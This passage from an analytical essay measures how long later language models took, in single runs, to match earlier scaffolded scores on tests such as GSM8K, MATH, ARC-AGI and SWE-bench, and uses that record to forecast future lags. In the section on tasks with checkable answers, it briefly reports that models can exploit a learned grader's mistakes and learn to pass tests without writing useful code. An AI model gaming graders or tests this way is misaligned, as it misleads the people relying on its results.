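| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Ability explains only about 30% of the variation across the 13 models, and the trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index but very different losses. The developer may matter as much as ability, since both Claude models did well without their own scaffold and both GPT-6 models in the table did badly.

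Liu and Han's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 agree with Ramp's. The model solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. METR (2026) had found much the same with older models, using its time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple loop as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

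McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep absorbing their scaffolds and engineers then delete the parts no longer needed. The Claude models' small losses fit this view, but training inside a scaffold can also make a model depend on it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, far more than models without that training. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers gain an advantage by improving a model and its scaffold together, though their data can't confirm it.

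Training can't replace running the model's commands and returning the results, which even the generic scaffolds in these comparisons do. Managing a long history is less clearly essential. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, so with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest tasks, while the other two scaffolds lost at most one attempt that way. But most of those 11 attempts were at tasks that the other scaffolds also failed.

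## The lags compared, and what explains them

The table below includes 19 scaffolds with a dated match. Single runs took a median of ten months to match them, with lags ranging from about a week to 31 months. Two more scaffolds still have no confirmed match. Where one release passed several scaffolded scores on the same test, the table keeps only the earliest score. The last column gives the share of a later model's errors that the same or a similar scaffold removed.

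| Scaffold | Test | Calls or samples | Scaffolded score | First matching single run | Lag in months | Errors removed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a verifier | GSM8K | 200 | 55%, Oct 2021 | PaLM, 58%, Apr 2022 | 6 (near tie) | – |
| AlphaCode | Codeforces | up to 1 million | 1238, Feb 2022 | o1-preview, 1258, Sept 2024 | 31 | – |
| PaLM, vote | GSM8K | 40 | 74.4%, Mar 2022 | GPT-4, 92.0%, Mar 2023 | 12 | 32% (tuned PaLM) |
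| Minerva, vote | MATH | 64 | 50.3%, June 2022 | GPT-4, 50.4%, Apr 2023 | 10 (tie) | 46% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Reflexion | HumanEval | varies | 91.0%, Mar–May 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92.0%, June 2024 | 13–15 | – |
| Tree of Thoughts | Game of 24 | 109–280 | 74%, May 2023 | GPT-4 with worked searches, 71%, Aug 2023 | 3 (tie) | 10% (GPT-4) |
| Process verifier | MATH | 1,860 | 78.2%, May 2023 | GPT-4o or o1-preview, 2024 | 12–15 | 28% (Qwen2.5-Math) |
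| Medprompt | MedQA | 5 | 90.2%, Nov 2023 | o1-preview, 94.9%, Sept 2024 | 10 | 14% (o1-preview, vote only) |
| AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces | up to 1 million | about 1900, Dec 2023 | o3, 2724, Dec 2024 | 12 | – |
| Greenblatt's programs | ARC-AGI-1 | 2,000 | 43%, June 2024 | o3, 53%, Apr 2025 | 10 | – |
| o1, vote | AIME 2024 | 64 | 83.3%, Sept 2024 | Grok 3, 83.9%, Feb 2025, or earlier | 3–5 | 58% (Grok 3) |
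| o1, reranked | AIME 2024 | 1,000 | 93%, Sept 2024 | o4-mini, Apr 2025 (probably) | 3–7 | – |
| o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 6 | 75.7%, Dec 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, 75%, Nov 2025 | 11 (tie) | – |
| o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 | 87.5%, Dec 2024 | GPT-5.2, 86.2%, Dec 2025 | 12 (tie) | perhaps 31% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | several | 70.3%, Feb 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7%, May 2025 | 3 | 27% (Sonnet 4) |
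| Claude Sonnet 4, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | several | 80.2%, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, about 80%, Nov 2025 | 6 (tie) | 21% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | several | 82%, Sept 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5, by Oct 2026 | at most 13 | – |
| Pang's program library | ARC-AGI-2 | not given | 26.0%, Sept 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31%, Nov 2025 | 2½ | 33% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
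| Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | not given | 54%, Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, 52.9%, Dec 2025 | ¼ (tie) | roughly 47% (GPT-5.2) |
| GenCluster | Informatics olympiad | 5,000 per subtask | 447 points, 2025 | none among open-weight models | over 10 | 57–67% (Nemotron) |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | IMO 2025 | many | 35 points, July 2025 | none confirmed | open | – |

The Codeforces, ARC-AGI and SWE-bench matches are looser than the rest, because they allowed several submissions or used an agent program.

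The lag for the process verifier is a range because sources disagree about GPT-4o's score. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 79% on the 500-problem version of MATH, which would mean it tied the verifier in May 2024. If the 60.3% given earlier is right, only later models matched the verifier. Epoch AI also lists GPT-4 Turbo at 74% in November 2023, so it took at most 17 months for a model to clearly beat Minerva's vote.

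The median lag is ten months at either end of the ranges, whether or not the open cases count as long lags. It depends more on which scaffolds are included. It falls to about six months if the count adds seven scores that the table omits as near duplicates and three scaffolds that a single run had already matched when they appeared.

The median lag is also about ten months when only matches by the developer of the model inside the scaffold are counted, for the 14 scaffolds where such a match can be dated. But individual lags change a lot. The lag for PaLM's vote falls from 12 months to seven, because Google's tuned PaLM tied with it before GPT-4 came out. The lag for Minerva's vote on MATH rises from ten months to as many as 23, the time until Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55%.

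The lags change little if the single run that matches a scaffold must also cost no more than the scaffold. Where costs or token counts are known for both, the single run cost less or used fewer tokens. In most other rows, a single run would have to be dozens or hundreds of times as long as one of the scaffold's samples to cost as much as the whole scaffold.

### How long general progress would have taken

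Models without reasoning training made five of the matches because they were more capable in general. In single runs, they passed the GPT-3 verifier, the two voting scaffolds, Reflexion and probably the process verifier, with a median lag of 12 months.

Reasoning training probably shortened the later lags. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At those rates, non-reasoning models would take about 23 months to gain the roughly 12 points that the best models gain in ten. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because developers have probably put less effort into non-reasoning models since o1.

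Lags have become shorter as progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The median lag is 12 months for the nine scaffolds published before that date and 6½ months for the ten later ones that models have matched. Models have not yet matched two other later scaffolds, and if those lags turn out to be long, the later median will be 8½ months. More frequent model releases could explain part of the change.

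### What falling prices predict

Falling prices give a separate prediction for each scaffold. Suppose a scaffold costs m times as much as one run, and the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, the scaffolded score costs as much as m/fᵗ of the original runs. It costs the same as one original run when fᵗ = m, so

expected lag in years = ln m / ln f

In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, a scaffold that makes 64 calls has an expected lag of ln 64 / ln 13 = 1.62 years, or about 19 months. With 1,000 calls, the expected lag is about 32 months.

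| Scaffold | Calls or samples | Expected lag in months | Observed lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medprompt | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| o3-preview | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| PaLM, vote | 40 | 17 | 12 |
| o1, vote | 64 | 19 | 3–5 |
| GPT-3 with a verifier | 200 | 25 | 6 |
| o1, reranked | 1,000 | 32 | 3–7 |
| Process verifier | 1,860 | 35 | 12–15 |
| Greenblatt's programs | 2,000 | 36 | 10 |
| AlphaCode 2 | 1 million | 65 | 12 |

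The formula is roughly right for the smallest scaffolds but predicts far too long a lag for the large ones. The large scaffolds' many calls improved results relatively little, because each extra sample tends to add less than the one before. The formula also assumes that the matching run uses no more compute than one of the original runs, whereas reasoning models can use much more. Some scaffolds also used old models. GPT-3 was more than a year old when OpenAI added the verifier, so developers had already had time to improve on it.

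The prediction also depends heavily on the estimate of how fast prices fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) put the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a 24.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of solving MATH-500 problems, but only a 3.23-fold fall for the 2024 AIME. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu used 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell about 1.7-fold a year (0.51 in natural logarithms).

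| Yearly fall | Expected lag with 64 calls | Expected lag with 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 8 years | 14 years |
| 3.23-fold | 43 months | 71 months |
| 5-fold | 31 months | 52 months |
| 10-fold | 22 months | 36 months |
| 13-fold | 19 months | 32 months |
| 24.5-fold | 16 months | 26 months |

The two lowest estimates are hard to reconcile with the observed lags. Zhu's index measures the prices of the models on sale, adjusted for capability, while the 13-fold estimate assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the cost per completed task. Costs fell much more slowly on AIME than on MATH, which would suggest a longer lag, yet single runs took less time to match o1's vote on AIME than Minerva's on MATH.

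The rate at which costs fall also slows with time. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that costs fall by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, and by 32% two years later. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then holds at 32%, the expected lag drops to about 14 months for 64 calls but stays at about 32 months for 1,000 calls.

None of these trends shows what would have happened without reasoning models. The 13-fold estimate covers 2023 to 2026, so reasoning training is one of the causes of the fall. The estimate also may not hold for earlier scaffolds, because the figures before 2023 are extrapolations, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes. One early price series in Epoch AI's older data does fit the estimate, with the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU falling from $60 per million tokens in November 2021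 to $2 in March 2023, or about 14-fold a year. But that series comes from one company's price list and doesn't account for how many tokens each answer takes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Another baseline is how much more training a model would need to do as well without a scaffold as it does with one. Davidson and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with a scaffold, and a model without one needs compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

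The gain from a scaffold usually had to be estimated from published scores. The small GPT-3 with a verifier beat a version that took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

Converting gains into months requires the growth rate of effective compute. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about three- to fourfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows at least tenfold a year.

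| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of progress at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, GSM8K | over 26 | over 17 |
| Labelling steps instead of final answers, MATH | about 8 | 11 |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many samples | over 100 | over 24 |
| LATS, a tree search that tests its code, HumanEval | over 10 | over 12 |

Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the gain from Tree of Thoughts, and their estimates for voting are unstable. They estimated that Minerva's extra training alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1,700 on MATH and by 5 on GSM8K, and that adding a vote raised these factors to 1,200,000 and 6. Dividing the second pair of factors by the first gives voting a factor of about 700 on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K, although voting added 17 points on MATH and 20 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausibly high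 and suspect they were wrong to assume that score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The method does help explain why PaLM caught up with the GPT-3 verifier in six months instead of 17. PaLM was larger and trained on 2.6 times as many tokens, so it used about eight times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting was worth another factor of nine on GSM8K. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 72, well above 26.

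Algorithms may also improve much faster than threefold a year for developers who are catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability halves every two months. At that rate, new models would match a gain of 26 in less than ten months, even with no increase in training compute.

### More tokens or better use of them

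Ho and Berg of Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning training. They estimate that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, with a range from 1 to 100 times, which is comparable to a year of ordinary progress. They attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning.

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord divided the gain differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the presumed base model for 3.7, fell slightly below the line. The gap at 3.5 Sonnet's token count is the part of the gain that came from using the same number of tokens better, and the rest came from writing more tokens.

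| Test | Better use of the same tokens | More tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two analyses disagree partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg attributed that version's improvement to training, while Ord separated out the effect of its longer answers. Ord's split is based on one pair of models. It also assumes a straight line, which can't hold near 0% or 100%, though Ord says a curve would not reverse the result.

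On the hardest MATH problems, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, which is close to the number of tokens a 40-sample vote uses. The model therefore still did much of the scaffold's extra computation, but within a single run. Training made the extra tokens far more useful, though. On competition problems, a vote over 64 GPT-4o answers would use about five times as many tokens as a typical DeepSeek-R1 run, yet it scores far lower.

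Epoch AI, replying to Ord, argues that the extra cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models may use more tokens because they take on longer tasks, without becoming more expensive relative to a person doing the same work. This distinction matters for the economics of AI but much less for the lags, because each lag is measured by comparing scores on the same test.

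### Absorption or overtaking

The judgments below rest on how developers trained the models, how the models behaved and what scaffolds still added.

| Match | Better explanation | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PaLM and PaLM's vote | Partial absorption | High | Same base model, trained on its own votes, but with much less gain on unpractised tests |
| GPT-4 with worked searches and Tree of Thoughts | Neither | High | The same model needed only a better prompt |
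| Reasoning models and Tree of Thoughts | Absorption | Moderate | They made more varied attempts, not more accurate ones |
| o1-preview and Medprompt | Absorption of the prompt's role, but not of the vote | Fairly high | Examples mostly stopped helping, while voting still helped |
| Ordinary models and the GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval scaffolds | Overtaking | Fairly high | Bigger or better-trained models, often with practice on similar problems |
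| o1-preview and o3, and the AlphaCode systems | Both | Low | o3 learned to test its programs, but OpenAI has disclosed little about its training |
| Grok 3 and o4-mini, and o1's vote and reranking | Overtaking | Moderate | Voting still removed 58% of Grok 3's errors |
| Later Claude models and parallel sampling | Overtaking | Moderate | Sampling kept removing 21–27% of errors |
| ARC-AGI matches | Unclear | Low | Developers may have trained on similar puzzles |

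The evidence that training absorbed a scaffold's benefit is clearest where the scaffold got the model to reason, search or check its work. There is little sign that training has absorbed the benefit of independent attempts. In the 12 rows of the first table with a later measurement, scaffolds still removed 10% to 67% of errors, mostly between 20% and 50%. Those measurements often involve different scaffolds and sample counts, so they can't show whether the benefit is slowly shrinking.

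## Using the record to forecast

Later models matched 19 of the 21 scaffolds compared above, after a median of ten months. To apply that record to a new scaffold, a forecaster has to accept four claims:

1. A scaffolded result shows that a score is within reach of current models.
2. Training can reward a model for the same result.
3. Developers will want to train for it.
4. The lag will be similar to past lags.

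The claim about reach usually holds, but it depends on what information and tools the scaffold had. When a program used the answer key to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising, the high score was weak evidence of GPT-3.5's own ability. A scaffold may also provide abilities that training can't, such as running commands or storing a history too long for the model to read.

Developers have strong reasons to train for famous tests and for work that customers pay for, but less reason to train for obscure tasks or tasks that a cheap scaffold already handles well enough. On GSM8K, training on similar problems explained almost all of newer models' lead at equal compute.

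A model can match a scaffold without being trained to do the scaffold's work. GPT-4 surpassed PaLM with majority voting mainly because it was a much better model. The forecast can therefore come true without such training, but it then depends on general progress.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The claim about training is the weakest. All 19 matches come from tests that a program can grade, either by checking a final number, a multiple-choice option or an output grid, or by running unit tests. Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs this kind of signal. The one scaffold in the comparison that needed human graders, Huang and Yang's pipeline for olympiad proofs, still has no confirmed match.

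The record therefore can't show how long the lag would be for giving legal advice, planning research or writing a good novel. Developers can train models on such tasks with a learned grader, but the models may exploit the grader's mistakes, as DeepSeek found. I expect longer lags on these tasks, but there is no data on how much longer.

Even in programming, models can improve faster at the parts of a task that tests can check than at the rest. Software maintainers reject many AI-written patches that pass automated tests. If training mostly teaches models to pass tests, a single run could match a scaffold's score well before its code is as useful as the scaffold's.

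### How earlier forecasts did

In 2023, people in AI safety disagreed about how much scaffolds would matter. Some predicted that for many tasks, a clumsy scaffold would do the job passably before any model could do it through training alone. They reasoned that extra calls to a model cost little compared with training a new one. Others expected companies such as OpenAI to rely on reinforcement learning and need only simple scaffolds.

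Both sides were partly right. Scaffolds came first on the Game of 24, ARC-AGI and programming contests, and reinforcement learning then let models do much of the same work themselves. But the comparison is biased towards the first prediction, because people mainly notice a scaffold when it beats the models of its day. At least three of the scaffolds in this history had already lost their lead when their results came out.

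Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that models were "hobbled" by being unable to use some of their abilities, partly because they had to answer almost at once. "Unhobbling" them would add to the gains from more compute and better algorithms. A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan, notice its errors and use a much longer chain of thought.

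OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, so this part of the forecast did very well. Its success is weaker evidence that outsiders could have predicted reasoning models from scaffolds, because Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until that spring, while o1 was in development. In the same series, he considered it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That forecast is still open.

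The most precise forecast came from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In February 2025, they predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. They then converted the predicted rating into a score with an S-shaped curve:

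rating = c · date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e · rating + f)))

The constants came from fitting the curves to existing models. In a test on 38 older models, the method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for a simple agent program and another for the best programs available. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

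| Agent program | Forecast for January 2026 | Comparable result by then |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent) |
| Best available | 87% | about 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with parallel sampling) |

The forecast for the best programs was good, only about five points too high, but the forecast for simple programs was 23 points too low. The predicted gap between the two was 33 points, and the actual gap was about five.

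Reasoning training probably explains much of the error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored it and might be too conservative. Their simple program also stopped after 50 messages, which may have held models back more than mini-SWE-agent does. If the newer models had seen some of the test problems in training, their real improvement was smaller.

The same forecasts imply a lag of 22 months. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best programs to reach 90% around March 2026 and simple ones to reach it in January 2028. Yet in the same month as the forecast, Anthropic reported 62.3% for a single attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already equal to the best scaffolded score for Claude 3.5. Anthropic used its own agent program, so the gain may not be entirely due to the model.

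A forecaster who ignored the trend lines and assumed plain agents would reach 62.2% within ten months would have been right, but would have underestimated how good they became. A scaffolded score is better read as a level that later models will probably pass than as a prediction of their scores.

### Scaffolds as an early warning

Safety evaluators could use this pattern to get earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company has decided that it needs stronger security before its models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Its current model fails the test alone but passes with a heavy scaffold. Based on the record so far, a model without a scaffold might pass within a few months to a year, so the company should start preparing immediately. Attackers can build scaffolds too, so the danger may already exist.

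If a model fails to reach a threshold even with a scaffold, that offers limited reassurance, because a new model can still pass it. o3 and GPT-4 scored far above the scaffolds they overtook.

Developers have made some allowance for such gains in their safety policies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. The company also told testers to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

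Six months between assessments may be too long. Five or six of the 19 lags were shorter than that, so a plain model could have matched the scaffold before the next assessment was due.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is meant to give early warning that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold.

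The best evidence on how to run such tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual. When the text became too long, the program replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could also submit many answers to the same problem, with or without being told whether each was right.

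They then divided the budget among ten independent runs instead of giving it all to one, and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. The table shows average results for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from dividing it among ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
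| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (hard medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

An evaluator who tried only longer runs or only separate attempts would miss much of the possible improvement. Longer runs did nothing for HealthBench scores, which improved most with separate attempts, but they mattered more on FrontierMath. These results overstate what a user would get, because a run was credited with its best submission even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, and no real user has a perfect judge to choose among ten runs.

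On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This is some of the best evidence that single runs increasingly do what used to require many samples, although it comes from only six models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. It is consistent with the steady gains from parallel sampling on SWE-bench Verified, because those scaffolds added computation instead of dividing a fixed amount.

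A warning test that relies on sampling could become less sensitive with each new model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing old and new models at the same budgets. Newer models made better use of the largest budgets, so a test with a small fixed limit can understate progress and make a lag look longer than it is.

### Reasons to doubt the next lag

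The record contains only 19 lags. If the next one came from the same distribution, it would have an 80% chance of falling between the second-shortest and the second-longest, about 2½ and 14 months. (With n past cases, the chance of falling between the i-th and j-th shortest is (j − i)/(n + 1), here 16/20.) The real uncertainty is larger, because this estimate leaves out the two scaffolds without a match.

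The cases also depend on one another. Only 12 or 13 models account for all 19 matches, and GPT-4 alone accounts for three. If OpenAI had launched GPT-4 six months later, several lags would have been longer.

Reasoning training may also have given models a one-time boost. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI had estimated that such training was worth roughly a year of ordinary progress. Without it, models might have taken nearly two years to match Medprompt instead of ten months, and forecasters can't count on another such boost.

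This objection is fair for the matches of late 2024 but weaker for later ones. The scaffolds that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 caught up with on ARC-AGI-2 used reasoning models, so the switch to reasoning can't explain those short lags.

Progress may have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

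If a scaffold is a fixed distance ahead of the plain model, doubling the rate of progress halves the time the model takes to catch up. The table applies this to the median of all 19 lags and to the median of the ten most recent, which fits METR's baseline period better.

| Rate of progress | A 10-month lag becomes | A 6½-month lag becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 7.7 months | 5.0 months |
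| 2 times | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 2.2 |

In practice, the lag would probably shrink less, because part of it is spent waiting for a release. If two of the 6½ months were waiting time, doubling the rate would shorten the lag only to about 4¼ months. Better models might also make larger scaffolds worthwhile, which would increase the scaffolds' initial lead.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The second matters less here because the lags also come from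 such tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

### A forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem

The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that agents wrote in Lean make a good test case because a computer can verify every step. The question to forecast is when one agent could do what the team of 1,000 did in November 2026.

The agent would get the same materials as the team: 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence outline and the 47 lemmas from the September proof. It could run Lean, keep notes and summarize its earlier work, but it could not start helpers or parallel attempts. This can't be a single run in the strict sense, because a proof as long as the team's is far more than a current model can write in one output. The team's proof was one-seventh the length of the 13-million-line original, or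 about 1.9 million lines. At ten tokens per line, that is 19 million tokens.

Speed is the main obstacle. Martin reports that the September team wrote roughly 6 billion output tokens and the November team a third as many, or about 2 billion. The November agents averaged 2 million tokens each in 28.7 hours, or 19 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for Lean. At that speed, one agent would need more than three years to write 2 billion tokens.

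A faster mode helps somewhat. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* says that Claude Fable 5.2 can run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. If the agent's whole working speed rose by that much, which is optimistic, it could write these amounts:

| Time limit | Tokens one agent could write | Reduction needed from 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7 hours, as in November | 5 million | 400-fold |
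| 11 days, as in September | 46 million | 43-fold |
| 30 days | 125 million | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 376 million | 5-fold |

The agent can't yet match the team's time, because just writing out a proof of that length would take more than four days. A 30-day limit is more useful because it tests ability as well as speed. To meet it, the agent would have to find a proof with about a sixteenth of the tokens.

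It seems that a lone agent could use fewer tokens than the November team. By the estimate above, the finished proof contained about 1% of the tokens that team wrote. The rest went on reasoning, failed attempts and coordination, and a lone agent would need no coordination. But it couldn't reduce the total much by proving fewer theorems. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the September team used 29,500 of the roughly 30,300 theorems it had proved.

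The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), about 750 helpers worked on it and divided it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. A lone agent would have to finish one subtask every 18 minutes to complete that many in 30 days, with no time left for the rest of the proof.

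Past savings suggest how long a 16-fold reduction might take. On FrontierMath, the tokens needed for the same score fell more than eightfold in eight months. At that pace, a 16-fold reduction would take about ten months, the same as the median lag. The threefold saving between the two Fermat proofs took only two months, but the second team started with lemmas from the first. However, McFadyen and colleagues found no clear fall in the tokens that newer models needed for the FrontierMath problems they could solve. Newer models improved mostly by solving more problems and solving them more reliably.

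A reasonable central estimate is therefore a lag of ten months, which gives September 2027, with an 80% range from March 2027 to November 2028. The early end assumes a lag of four months, about half the recent median. The late end allows for token use falling less than half as fast as it did on FrontierMath.

The forecast assumes that somebody seriously tries. Companies may not bother, since a team finishes much sooner and a lone agent has no obvious commercial advantage. The forecast also assumes that the model hasn't learned the published proof in training. A fairer test might use another theorem that a team of similar size had just formalized.

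An 80% range should miss one time in five, so one miss would not refute the method. Token use is a better check. The central estimate assumes that by April 2027 a comparable proof will take about 500 million output tokens, whether a team or a lone agent writes it. If the best systems still need close to 2 billion at the end of 2027, that assumption is false. If well-funded attempts with a 30-day limit keep failing at Langlands–Tunnell after November 2028, the lags from small scaffolds are probably a poor guide to large teams of agents.
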